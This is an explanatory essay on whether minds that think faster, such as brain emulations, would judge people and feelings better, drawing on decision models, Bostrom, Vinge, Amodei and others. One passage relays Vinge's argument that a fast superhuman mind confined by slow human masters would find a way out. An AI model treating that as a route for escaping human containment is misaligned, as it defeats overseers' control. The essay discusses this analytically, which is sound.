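# Does thinking faster improve judgement about people and feelings?

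## What it means to think faster, and what counts as good judgement about people

Digital minds are minds that would run as software on computers, and many people who write about them expect them to think far faster than humans. Extra speed helps with calculation, but people disagree about whether it would also help a mind to read feelings, settle quarrels, control its own anger and treat others well. Some think it would. Others think it would add output without adding wisdom, or would even make judgement worse. They disagree partly because "faster" can mean several different things, and partly because it is hard to tell good judgement about people from bad.

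Suppose a human and a digital mind are partners, and they are quarrelling. The digital partner has a speed-up factor of 100, so it lives 100 seconds for every second on the clock. The human says "you never listen to me" and then pauses for two seconds, which for the digital partner last 200 seconds, a little over three minutes. It could go back over the past month of conversations, work out what set the remark off, and draft an apology and then a better one. It could also spend the time listing every occasion when it did listen. Either way, it hears nothing new from the human until they speak again.

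A factor of 100 is small next to some other estimates. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a mind on such hardware could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. This estimate describes what physics allows and doesn't predict when anyone will build such a mind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add that operators can slow down or halt a digital computer as well as speed it up. So the mind in the quarrel could slow to its partner's pace whenever that worked better.

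### Three meanings of "faster"

Clock speed is the number of mental steps a mind takes per second, measured by an outside clock. Doubling it doesn't change the steps, so the mind goes through the same train of thought in half the time, makes the same mistakes and reaches the same conclusion.

In everyday speech, people also call someone fast if they decide after very little thought. Such a person uses less thinking time, which is the amount of thinking that goes into one decision, counted in the thinker's own steps. A deadline cuts a person's thinking time but leaves the brain's clock speed unchanged. Experiments that put people under time pressure are therefore evidence about haste, and only indirectly about clock speed. By contrast, the digital partner in the quarrel gets a hundred times as much thinking time as a human would from the same two-second pause.

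Finally, a mind can be fast because each of its steps accomplishes more. An experienced nurse may see at a glance that a patient is frightened, while a student needs a minute of conversation to tell. The nurse is faster because practice has taught them where to look, not because their neurons fire faster.

Computers can do many things at once, which slightly complicates what it means to think faster. Genewein and colleagues distinguish speeding up a sequence of computations from running more of them in parallel. A digital mind could weigh a hundred possible replies side by side without a higher clock speed. But parallel work helps only with problems that split into independent parts. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, contrasts adding up a long list of numbers, which many processors can share, with calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another, where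 each stage depends on the one before. Much of a conversation is like the second problem, because what to say next depends on how the other person took the last remark.

### Faster minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), in a chapter on the forms that a superhuman mind could take. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". (Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together.)

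"Qualitatively smarter" is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains it as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, whether or not the mind is quicker at the tasks humans can do. The chapter illustrates this with the gap between humans and other animals, and with people who lack a particular mental capacity that others have. Someone who cannot recognise faces does not gain the ability by staring for longer. A quality superintelligence might notice patterns in a friend's moods that no human would ever notice, while a speed superintelligence would notice what a perceptive human could, given enough time.

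Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation on fast hardware. A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as that person does. Milan reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could spend hours watching it sink towards the carpet while the friend's body took on the look of a "frozen oops". The emulation would have hours to study the friend's face, but the face would not go through any more expressions than usual.

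Emulations are a good test case because they differ from the original person only in clock speed. An emulation of a short-tempered man has his temper, memories and blind spots. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether a program is more intelligent than one that behaves identically but runs slower, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Hutter is surer that speed does not explain why humans are more intelligent than dogs. The writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point with the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed.

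The two forms are less separate over the long run. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, and so could indirectly achieve whatever they can. A very fast human-like mind could spend what felt like centuries studying psychology and then redesign itself to have better judgement. We can't infer from this how well it would handle a quarrel this evening.

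### A model of a quick choice

The drift diffusion model, a standard mathematical model of quick decisions in psychology, shows how each kind of speed affects accuracy. Suppose a partner says "I'm fine" and the listener has to decide whether they are sincere or hurt. In the model, the listener keeps a tally of evidence, which starts midway between two thresholds, one for each answer. The tone of voice pushes the tally towards "hurt", a half-smile pushes it back towards "sincere", and random noise shifts it throughout. The listener decides when the tally reaches one of the thresholds.

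Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, set out the three main quantities:

- The drift rate, v, is the average amount of evidence the listener takes in per unit of time. It depends on how clear the evidence is and how efficiently the person processes it.
- The threshold separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds. A cautious person sets them far apart, and a person in a hurry sets them close together.
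- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the words and moving the muscles to answer.

Writing s for the strength of the noise, two formulas give the results:

Chance of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The second formula leaves out non-decision time.

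Let v = 1 and s = 1. With a = 2, the listener is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Under time pressure, the listener might halve the separation to a = 1. The average decision then takes 0.23 seconds, but accuracy falls to 73%. This is the speed–accuracy trade-off, the rule that a given mind makes more errors when it decides sooner.

Doubling the clock speed instead fits twice as many steps into each outside second, so evidence and noise both build up twice as fast, and v and s² both double. With the thresholds unchanged, accuracy depends on v divided by s², which stays the same, so the listener is still right 88% of the time but takes half as long. To become more accurate, it has to use the saved time to think more. If it moves the thresholds apart until it again takes 0.76 outside seconds, a rises to about 3.28 and accuracy to 96%.

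| Case | Chance of being right | Mean decision time (outside seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mind, a = 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Same mind in a hurry, a = 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Double clock speed, same thresholds | 88% | 0.38 |
| Double clock speed, saved time spent on thought, a ≈ 3.28 | 96% | 0.76 |
| Ordinary clock speed, each step twice as informative (v = 2, a = 2) | 98% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary mind that misreads the evidence (v = −1, a = 2) | 12% | 0.76 |
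| Double clock speed, same misreading, a ≈ 3.28 | 4% | 0.76 |

The last two rows matter most for judgement about people. A negative drift rate means that the evidence, as the listener interprets it, points to the wrong answer. For example, a partner may go quiet when hurt, but the listener grew up in a house where silence meant contempt. The listener then takes each further second of silence as more proof of contempt. Extra thought averages out the noise but not the misreading, so accuracy drops from 12% to 4%.

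Higher speeds widen the contrast. At a speed-up factor of 10, a mind that used the whole 0.76 seconds would make roughly one error in four million decisions if its reading pointed the right way, and would be right only about that often if it pointed the wrong way. Suppose a mind reads nine situations in ten the right way round and one in ten backwards. At ordinary speed, with a = 2, it is right about 80% of the time. Doubling its clock speed and spending the gain on thought raises that to 87%. Further increases bring it closer to 90% but never past it, because more thought doesn't correct the situations it reads backwards. How much speed helps therefore depends heavily on how many of a mind's errors about people come from noise and how many come from misreading.

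The model describes single choices between two options, usually ones that take about a second, so it can describe a quarrel only roughly. Researchers do use it to study how people read feelings, though. Sanches, Cryns and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort*, fitted it to data from an emotion task done by 195 healthy adults from a group aged 53 to 95. In each of 160 trials, participants saw a face somewhere between neutral and a full expression of an emotion such as anger or fear, and chose between two labels for it. The program adjusted the strength of the expressions during the task to keep each person right about two-thirds of the time. Drift rate was associated with age on this task and on a memory task, but not on a task about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

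People begin to slow down on simple decision tasks in early adulthood, so their processing speed, meaning quickness on simple timed tasks, appears to fall. In *Mental speed is high until age 60*, von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) used the model to analyse data from more than a million people. They traced the early slowing to greater caution and longer non-decision time, while the rate at which people took in evidence stayed high until about 60. Two people can therefore answer equally quickly for different reasons, and a quick answer alone does not show whether someone thinks efficiently or stopped weighing the evidence early.

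### Evidence that arrives at the outside world's pace

The gain from 88% to 96% depends on the assumption that a faster mind can take in evidence faster. That is reasonable when the mind already has the evidence, such as memories of earlier quarrels or the implications of a sentence it has just heard. It fails when the missing evidence is something the partner has yet to say or do. Then v and s per outside second stay at 1 whatever the clock speed, so a mind with a speed-up factor of 100 still needs 0.76 outside seconds to be right 88% of the time. It experiences that time as 76 seconds, most of it spent waiting.

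Hutter argues that if a mind and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, only the pace changes, so two emulations quarrelling with each other at 100 times human speed would quarrel exactly as they would at ordinary speed. If only the mind speeds up, it receives less information per unit of its own time but can think more about what it has. Hutter expects this to make it more reflective and its decisions better, but allows that there may be a limit to what thought can extract from limited information. The comparison also depends on how time is measured. The faster mind decides more intelligently per second of outside time, but per second of its own time its decisions are better reasoned and less well informed.

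Sandberg puts more weight on the shortage of information. However fast a mind computes, it has to wait for enough evidence before deciding, or accept more uncertainty. Faster senses do not remove the problem. A camera that takes more pictures per second collects less light in each, so every picture is dimmer and noisier. Sandberg also notes that the slowest participant in any interaction sets the overall speed.

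In the quarrel, the digital partner can work out a lot from "you never listen to me" in its 200 seconds. It may be able to rule out most explanations and choose the best question to ask next. But it may still need the human's answer to know whether they want an apology, a change of habits or just ten minutes of attention, and thinking faster doesn't make that answer come sooner.

### Four abilities and how researchers score them

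"Judgement about people" covers at least four abilities, and someone can have one without the others. A good con artist, for example, reads people very well but treats them badly.

Reading others means working out what they believe, want, intend or feel, which psychologists call theory of mind. For feelings, they measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely a judgement of someone's feelings matches that person's own report. In a typical test, two people talk on camera. One of them then watches the recording and notes what they were feeling at various moments, and a third person watches the same recording and guesses those feelings. Tests with photographs are simpler to run but have a weaker standard. Sanches and colleagues counted an answer as right if it named the emotion that the face displayed, so their test did not measure whether people could tell what the person in the picture felt.

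Choosing how to treat others is a separate skill, and researchers often study it with games played for money. Four players might each receive 10 coins and decide how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 20 coins. If one player keeps all 10 coins while the rest put in everything, that player ends up with 25 and the others with 15 each, so the group's total falls from 80 to 70. This total gives a clear score for cooperation, as long as everyone accepts that it is the thing to maximise.

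Emotion regulation means changing the strength or course of one's own emotion. In some tests, people are given a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, and choose which of several responses would handle the feelings best. The right answer is the one that a panel of experts preferred. This measures whether people know what to do, but many people who know what to do don't do it.

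Acting well in live conversation draws on all of these at once, usually with only a fraction of a second between turns. It is the hardest to test in a laboratory, so researchers often ask friends to rate how considerate or supportive somebody is. Unlike a laboratory test, friends can draw on years of seeing the person, including on bad days, but their ratings may be biased because they like the person.

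Each standard for good judgement about people depends on somebody's view or choice of goal, whereas anyone can check that 17 × 24 is 408 by using a second method. People misreport their own feelings, sometimes out of politeness and sometimes because they have not noticed that they are angry. Expert panels may share the assumptions of their profession or culture, and a test scored against their consensus would mark down a mind with better judgement wherever it disagreed with them. Nobody can see what would have happened after a different response. If a partner calms down after an apology, a moment of silence might have worked just as well.

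Acting on a judgement about someone's feelings can also change those feelings. Telling a calm person "you're obviously furious" is fairly likely to make them angry, which makes a wrong judgement correct.

A digital partner that thinks at 100 times human speed can check its own arithmetic, so it would find a mistake in a hundredth of the time a human would need. But to find out whether it has misread its partner, it has to say something and see how the partner reacts, perhaps over the following week, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait.

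## The view that faster thinking helps with people as much as with sums

The argument that fast minds would be good with people starts from the idea that brains produce charm and tact just as they produce arithmetic. If a faster mind can do more sums in a second, it should also be able to understand more about people in a second.

### Social skill as work done by the brain

The first half of this case is that social skill is part of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *The Power of Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He says many people hear "intelligence" and think of book smarts, picturing a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They then object that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". His model of intelligence is a human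 being with the full range of human abilities, not the savant in the film *Rain Man*.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a page titled *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they accept that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, chief executives or pop stars. But they define intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's power to move a crowd to tears. They add that people may have no conscious control over the behaviour that makes them charismatic, though their brains still produce it.

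Bostrom (1998) included the same idea in a definition of superintelligence, long before distinguishing between speed and quality superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* required a superintelligence to outdo even the most gifted people by a wide margin in almost everything, including scientific creativity and "general wisdom and social skills". A machine with superhuman mathematical ability but poor social skills would therefore not qualify. The definition only sets out what counts as a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that a mind with one of these abilities will have the others. It also doesn't specify what greater wisdom would consist of.

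The social intelligence hypothesis gives this view some support. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) describes the hypothesis, according to which human brains adapted first for living in groups. People who could coordinate and share knowledge could settle in many different environments, and reasoning and problem solving came as by-products. If that is right, people do sums with abilities that evolved for dealing with each other. But the social abilities the paper lists include making friends and maintaining friendships through frequent interaction, which takes time however fast anyone thinks.

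*Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, argues against imagining AIs as nerdy humans who are brilliant at technology but clueless about people. Persuasion is a skill, though a different one from proving theorems, and a much smarter mind might match the "charming sociopaths" who win friends without normal human emotions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change somebody's mind. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, reports that they were also better than canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. So at least one social skill, persuasion, doesn't require a human body or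 upbringing, though people can be persuasive without being kind.

### More thought in each moment

None of this involves speed yet. Speed comes in through an argument whose parts are scattered across several writers:

1. Reading people and choosing how to treat them is information processing.
2. Live dealings with people leave little time for it.
3. A faster mind fits more processing into the same moment.
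4. So a faster mind will generally handle people better.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares microprocessors with neurons and estimates that AIs could think a million to a billion times faster than humans. At the low end of that range, an AI could do more than 11 days of human thinking in each second it spent deciding what to say. The paper concludes that a human would find it nearly impossible to come out ahead in a high-stakes negotiation with such an AI.

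The argument does not depend on such a large factor. At a speed-up of 10,000, one second gives almost three hours of thinking time. Even at 100, it gives more than a minute and a half, which is longer than most people ever spend on one sentence of a conversation.

Bostrom denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. Its members have vast brainpower between them, but they can't pool it in the second or two before a reply is due. Genewein and colleagues mention a related measure, the "embodiment factor", which they credit to Lawrence. It is a mind's internal processing capacity divided by the rate at which it takes in and gives out information. If a human keeps talking at the usual pace, a digital partner that starts thinking 100 times faster has 100 times as much processing available for every word it hears or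 says.

### A hurtful remark at two speeds

Suppose Ana is at a family dinner and her brother says, "You only come home when you need money." She has about two seconds to reply before her silence seems like an answer. Thinking at ordinary speed, she has time for roughly one idea, which is that he still owes her money for the car.

Now suppose Ana is a brain emulation with a speed-up factor of 100. Two seconds give her 200 seconds of thinking time, which she might spend like this (the durations are only illustrative):

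| What Ana does before she answers | Her own time | Outside time |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the retort and holds it back | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Recalls what her brother said last year | 60 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Looks for a kinder reading of the remark | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Imagines how he would take three replies | 60 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Chooses her words | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
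| Total | 200 seconds | 2 seconds |

Ana remembers him saying last year that he was looking after their father alone, so perhaps his complaint about money is really that she is never there. Mentioning the car would start a fight in front of their father, and he would think she was dodging if she made a joke. She answers in time with "You've been doing all this by yourself, haven't you?" At ordinary speed, the same thinking would take more than three minutes, and she would probably come up with that reply on the drive home.

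This is the most convincing form of the argument. The emulation has time, before it must speak, to do the thinking that the original Ana would do on the drive home, though it is no kinder or cleverer than she is.

But the happy ending depends on what Ana already knows and believes. If she is convinced that her brother has always envied her, she may search last year's conversations for signs of envy and imagine him reacting to each reply as an envious man would, so that after 200 seconds she has a better retort. If he never told her about looking after their father, she could still think of that explanation, along with a dozen others, but she would have no good way to choose between them without asking him.

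### When lack of time is the problem

Thinking faster can only prevent errors that came from too little time to think. Suppose Ana mishandles 20 tense moments a year. In eight of them she speaks too soon and would know better a minute later. In seven she misreads the other person, and would still misread them after an hour. In the remaining five she understands the other person and wants to hurt them. Thinking faster can prevent at most the first eight, which leaves 12. Somebody whose 20 failures all came from speaking too soon could avoid nearly all of them.

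The argument needs evidence about why people make mistakes with each other, and the location of charisma in the brain doesn't provide any. Brains also produce grudges, bad moods and fear of embarrassment. Some mental processes improve with more steps. A longer search through memory tends to turn up more, and someone who imagines five replies may find a better one than someone who imagines two. Other processes, such as recognising a friend's face, finish quickly and gain little from further work. And some people go over a grudge for years without weakening it.

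Hutter says that more computation leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision procedure puts it to good use. Yudkowsky and Soares include a similar condition in their supplement. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they expect computers to outpace humans at a kind of calculation soon after people first work out how to make them do the right sort of computation. People worked this out for multiplication long ago, but nobody has written down the right procedure for comforting a friend.

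*Superintelligence FAQ* describes moving an AI as clever as Einstein to a computer 200 times faster. Even if the AI had the same thoughts, it would have them 200 times sooner, so a mind that made one great discovery every five years would make one roughly every week. The extra speed is useful because Einstein's thoughts were good and a discovery in physics is worth having whenever it arrives, but a tactless person on the same computer would just reach the same tactless conclusions sooner.

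People also often have plenty of time to decide how to treat each other. A person who gets a hurtful letter can take a week to answer it, and siblings can quarrel over a will for years. People are often cruel in letters and rehearsed speeches, which suggests that haste isn't the main reason they treat each other badly. Thinking faster helps more in a crisis call or a shouting match, where the next sentence matters and nobody can take an hour to think.

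The persuasion experiments partly test whether a faster pace helps in live conversation. In one that Clark describes, researchers gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved, but the AI still moved people's views by 4.1 percentage points more than they did. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead fell to zero.

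That is good evidence that output per minute matters in an argument, but much weaker evidence that faster thinking does. The researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's writing together, so the result doesn't show what extra thinking alone would have added. Under those limits, people's ratings of the AI fell most on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. The AI seems to have been winning largely by supplying more information, and Ana's brother already has enough of that.

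Some of what makes people effective with others lies outside their own heads. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* mostly accepts that charm is a form of social intelligence, but argues that much personal power works like a key. A rich person is powerful because banks and companies respond to their signature, and a cleverer person with the wrong signature gets nothing. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* holds that people get others to collaborate mainly through authority and trust, and much less through clever scheming. Both posts are about power, but the point also applies to family quarrels. Ana's grandmother might end the quarrel with one sentence because both of them have trusted her all their lives. A guest without that trust could think of the same sentence much sooner and only make things worse by saying it.

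Quickness might lose some of its charm once it became common. Friends tend to rate quick thinkers as more charismatic, but nobody can buy a faster brain today. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts that in a society of brain emulations, the emulations would show off with clever speech more than with fast speech, because speed would be easy to buy.

### Whether a fast mind can simply wait

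Defenders of fast minds can argue that thinking faster doesn't force anyone to speak sooner, and that people who worry about haste may be confusing speed of thought with time pressure. Ana at 100 times human speed can still answer after two seconds, or tomorrow. She has all her old options and some new ones, so her best option must be at least as good as it was.

Digital hardware would allow this because it can slow down or stop, and Hanson expects emulations to vary their speed temporarily. Ana could do her 200 seconds of thinking, then slow to her brother's pace to watch his face while she speaks. Waiting may also make a good impression. According to NYU's *Faster Isn't Better*, research led by Oded Nov found that users rated a chatbot most useful when it took nine seconds to answer. But those ratings measure users' impressions and give little evidence about whether pausing improved the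 answers.

Having a better option doesn't mean choosing it, however. Suppose the original Ana snaps back half a second after an insult. The emulation goes through the same steps, so its retort is ready after five thousandths of a second of outside time. If it speaks as soon as it feels ready, it has done no more thinking than the original Ana did, and the fight only starts sooner. To benefit from its speed, it has to match its brother's pace and hold back a finished retort for what feels like more than three minutes. Someone who can't wait ten seconds before answering may not be able to wait that long either.

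Designers could avoid this by making the system hold every reply until a full outside second has passed. This would prevent instant retorts without requiring self-control from Ana, but she might spend the extra time getting angrier.

Longer waits are harder to use well. If Ana sleeps on the matter for eight hours but keeps running at full speed, she has to get through 33 days of her own time. She could slow to human speed so that the night felt like one night, but then she would get no more thinking done than anyone else. She would also have to decide to slow down while she was still angry, unless someone else controlled her speed.

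Cost might also discourage patience. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so a mind that sat idle at full speed would pay for every pause. It could slow down to save money or fill the pauses with other work. Hanson expects managers to run fast so they can coordinate more tasks and supervise more people. A manager who spends every pause in a conversation on someone else's problem isn't using that time to look for a kinder reading of what the first person said.

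The argument from more thought per moment applies mainly to fast minds dealing with slower ones. If Ana's brother were an emulation running at the same speed as her, her two-second pause would feel to him like more than three minutes of silence, so she would be as short of time as a human talking to another human. Hanson predicts that emulations would cluster at a limited number of speeds, so many of their dealings would probably be with minds as fast as their own.

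A fast thinker does lose one ability, which is to show that a remark was spontaneous. Ana's brother may care whether her "I'm sorry" was spontaneous or drafted. Once he knows that she has three minutes to prepare every sentence, he can't tell which it was, even if she blurts it out the instant he stops talking.

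## The view that speed adds output but not wisdom

People who expect speed to add output without wisdom point out that three minutes of preparation might give Ana a better apology but wouldn't change Ana. They accept that a fast mind would write more letters, read more books and get through more disputes than a slow one, but they doubt its judgement about people would be much better, for three reasons. More steps of thinking may only repeat what the mind can already do. The mind may need something it can only get from outside itself. And good judgement may depend on things like goodwill, which thinking alone may never produce. A mind could avoid any one of these problems and still have the other two.

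### A thousand years of a dog's life

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a mind that thinks as a human does but much faster "weak superhumanity", which is close to what Bostrom later called a speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, but thought the difference would be profound. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

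Thinking faster probably doesn't improve judgement about people and feelings. Dogs read their owners' moods quite well, and with more time a dog might get a little better at it. But it would never work out that its owner is short-tempered because of a letter from the bank, since it doesn't know what a bank is and can't find out by thinking. A dog thinking a million times faster than normal would get through a thousand years of thought in about nine hours and still not understand the cause.

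Yet Vinge expected even weak superhumanity to be powerful. The dog appears in a discussion of whether people could keep a superhuman mind locked up. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with little access to the outside world and masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that the prisoners would surely find a way out over some years of their own time. (Vinge also thought that such a mind would probably burn out within weeks of outside time.) So extra time lets a human work out something new, even if it doesn't do the same for a dog.

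One difference is that humans can run what-ifs in their heads, while animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, as Vinge mentions earlier in the essay. People can also write down a conclusion and later find that it was wrong. Ana might decide after an hour that her brother is greedy, then remember that he paid for their father's new boiler, and drop the idea. Extra time gives a mind like this more chances to correct itself as well as to repeat itself, so the dog is a poor guide to what a human-level mind would learn from it.

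The dog analogy works better for particular gaps in ability. A mind that lacks an ability and can't build it from the abilities it has is in the dog's position in that respect. A mind also corrects only the mistakes it can recognise. Nobody knows how much of ordinary people's bad judgement about each other comes from gaps like these.

Vinge thought that a mind would eventually run out of uses for extra time. If its capacity stayed the same, it would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, though Vinge gives no evidence for that figure. If it takes 3,000 years, a mind sped up 100 times would get there in 30 outside years, and one sped up a million times in about a day. Vinge suggests that the mind could grow to avoid this, but wonders what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the one it used to be. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that growth would bring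 more sympathy with ordinary humans.

Copying a mind might help it more than speeding it up. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013), Jeff Kaufman says that thinking speed doesn't seem to be a major limit on having good ideas, and he is more impressed by being able to save an emulation and run it again from the same point. If an emulated woman, Ana, were unsure how to take her brother's words, one copy of her could start with a firm assurance that he was only tired, and another with an assurance that he meant every word. Each could follow the thought through without the strain of keeping both possibilities in mind. A reply that both copies liked would be fairly safe, though both would still have Ana's blind spots.

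### Facts that thinking can't supply

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, responded to people who expected a superhuman AI to transform technology within days of its arrival. Kelly argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and contemplating all the existing papers, because the answer depends on experiments that take months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He wrote that a mind that never tested anything would have "thoughts but not results".

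A fast mind might try to replace the experiments with simulations. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. People then have to check it against the real thing, which happens at the real thing's pace. When Ana tries out three replies in her head, she is simulating her brother. The simulation is fast because it leaves out details such as his headache or the phone call he took before dinner.

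A description that leaves things out can still predict well, though. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except how it moves. Ana's sketch of her brother may likewise predict very well which jokes he will hate, but only his reaction can show her whether it lacks something that matters tonight.

The writer Gwern looks at a more extreme case in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*. The chamber, from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, opens once a day, and a year passes for the two people inside between openings. They can't leave early or send messages. Gwern concludes that a researcher would gain surprisingly little from the year. Researchers constantly explain and defend their work to other people, and without that they pursue dead ends, make small but fatal mistakes, or reinvent what another field has long known. They can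 easily waste a month this way, so they could also waste the year. Company would help, but small groups can also talk themselves into bad ideas.

If Ana went into the chamber straight after the dinner, she might come out with a well-argued case against her brother that one remark from him over breakfast would have disproved.

But Gwern also argues that a brain emulation could run just as fast without most of the chamber's drawbacks. It could use the internet, though this would seem slow, and do other work while it waited. It wouldn't age, so it would have time for a dozen PhDs. Gwern suspects that people who see little value in speed are picturing a mind sealed in the chamber.

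That reply works well for research, but it helps less with Ana's brother. She can ask him over an open line what he meant, but if he sleeps on his answer, she waits for months of her own time. She could fill those months with other work, but she wouldn't learn anything about him from it, and even from a PhD in psychology she would mostly learn about people in general.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most systematic account of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that once intelligence is plentiful, other things will hold a task back, just as an air force that is out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He therefore thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The AI he has in mind works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in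 millions of copies, but the essay lists five things that could still limit it: the slow pace of the outside world (including "anything involving communicating with people"), a lack of data, complexity that nobody can untangle, constraints that come from humans, and the laws of physics.

The first four all apply at a family dinner. Ana's brother answers at his own pace, and she knows little about the month he has had. She could learn a lot about it by reading his private messages, but that would wrong him. How well the evening goes may also depend on whether their father walks in at the wrong moment.

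Complexity also makes it hard to look far ahead in a conversation. If there are five plausible things to say at each turn, imagining every possible course of the conversation takes Ana five times as much thought for each further turn. Thinking 100 times faster therefore lets her look fewer than three turns further ahead, and thinking 10,000 times faster fewer than six. A good talker avoids most of this work by ignoring the unlikely replies, but speed doesn't provide a feel for which replies are unlikely.

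Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to the time chamber. When someone speeds up one part of a task, the other parts still take as long as before. For a fast mind dealing with a slow person, this gives

outside time = W + T/S

where W is the time spent talking to the other person and waiting for them, T is the thinking time and S is the speed-up factor. Suppose that making up with her brother takes Ana 10 hours of thought and 90 hours of talking and waiting, spread over several months.

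| Case | Thinking (outside hours) | Talking and waiting (outside hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Speed-up factor of 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 90.1 |
| Speed-up factor of 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 90 | just over 90 |
| Factor of 100, with ten times as much thought and half as much talking and waiting | 1 | 45 | 46 |

A calculation that took Ana 10 hours at ordinary speed would take her six minutes at 100 times that speed. The reconciliation would still take 90% as long as before, and thinking a million times faster would save only another six minutes.

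Writers disagree about how firm such limits are. Amodei expects them to slow progress a lot at first, then less as intelligence makes it possible to get round them. He thinks a large group of very smart people could greatly speed up progress even on some social problems. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) responds that human imperfections and existing institutions will slow things down more than Amodei allows. But a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be sure there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks. They are all arguing about progress across a whole society, where a clever reform can sometimes replace a slow institution, whereas Ana has to wait for her brother's own answer.

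### Getting more out of each answer

The last row of the table is the best reply to all this, because extra thought might reduce how much talking Ana needs to do. Amodei suggests something similar for laboratories, where an AI might learn more from a first round of experiments and so aim the second at the key questions.

Suppose Ana can think of 16 equally likely explanations for what her brother said, and he will answer yes-or-no questions truthfully. If she asks about one explanation at a time, she needs 8.4 questions on average. If she finds questions that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, such as "Is it about something I did this year?", she needs only four. Finding such questions takes thought, and there is little time for that during a conversation, so thinking faster could roughly halve the number of answers she needs.

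However, no amount of thinking can take the number below four, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight possibilities, not 16. Ana also needs the true explanation to be on her list. If it isn't, she may narrow the list efficiently but still end up with a wrong explanation.

A real brother dodges questions, and by the fourth one he may feel interrogated. He could reveal more in answer to a single open question, such as "What's this year been like for you?" Plenty of tactful people ask that without needing three minutes to think of it. So a fast mind can probably learn more from each reaction, but mainly in live conversation, because anyone has days to choose their questions between conversations.

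### Influence that other people grant

Ana could understand her brother perfectly and still be the wrong person to tell him so. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel arrives at the importance of trust by questioning a definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel finds this absurd and concludes that power must come largely from something else. An American president is powerful because the office carries the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, had enormously valuable ideas but died in poverty.

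Standing matters in families too, which is why the grandmother could end the quarrel with one sentence. For Ana to gain that kind of standing, her brother would probably have to see her behave differently, and her thinking faster would not make him see it sooner.

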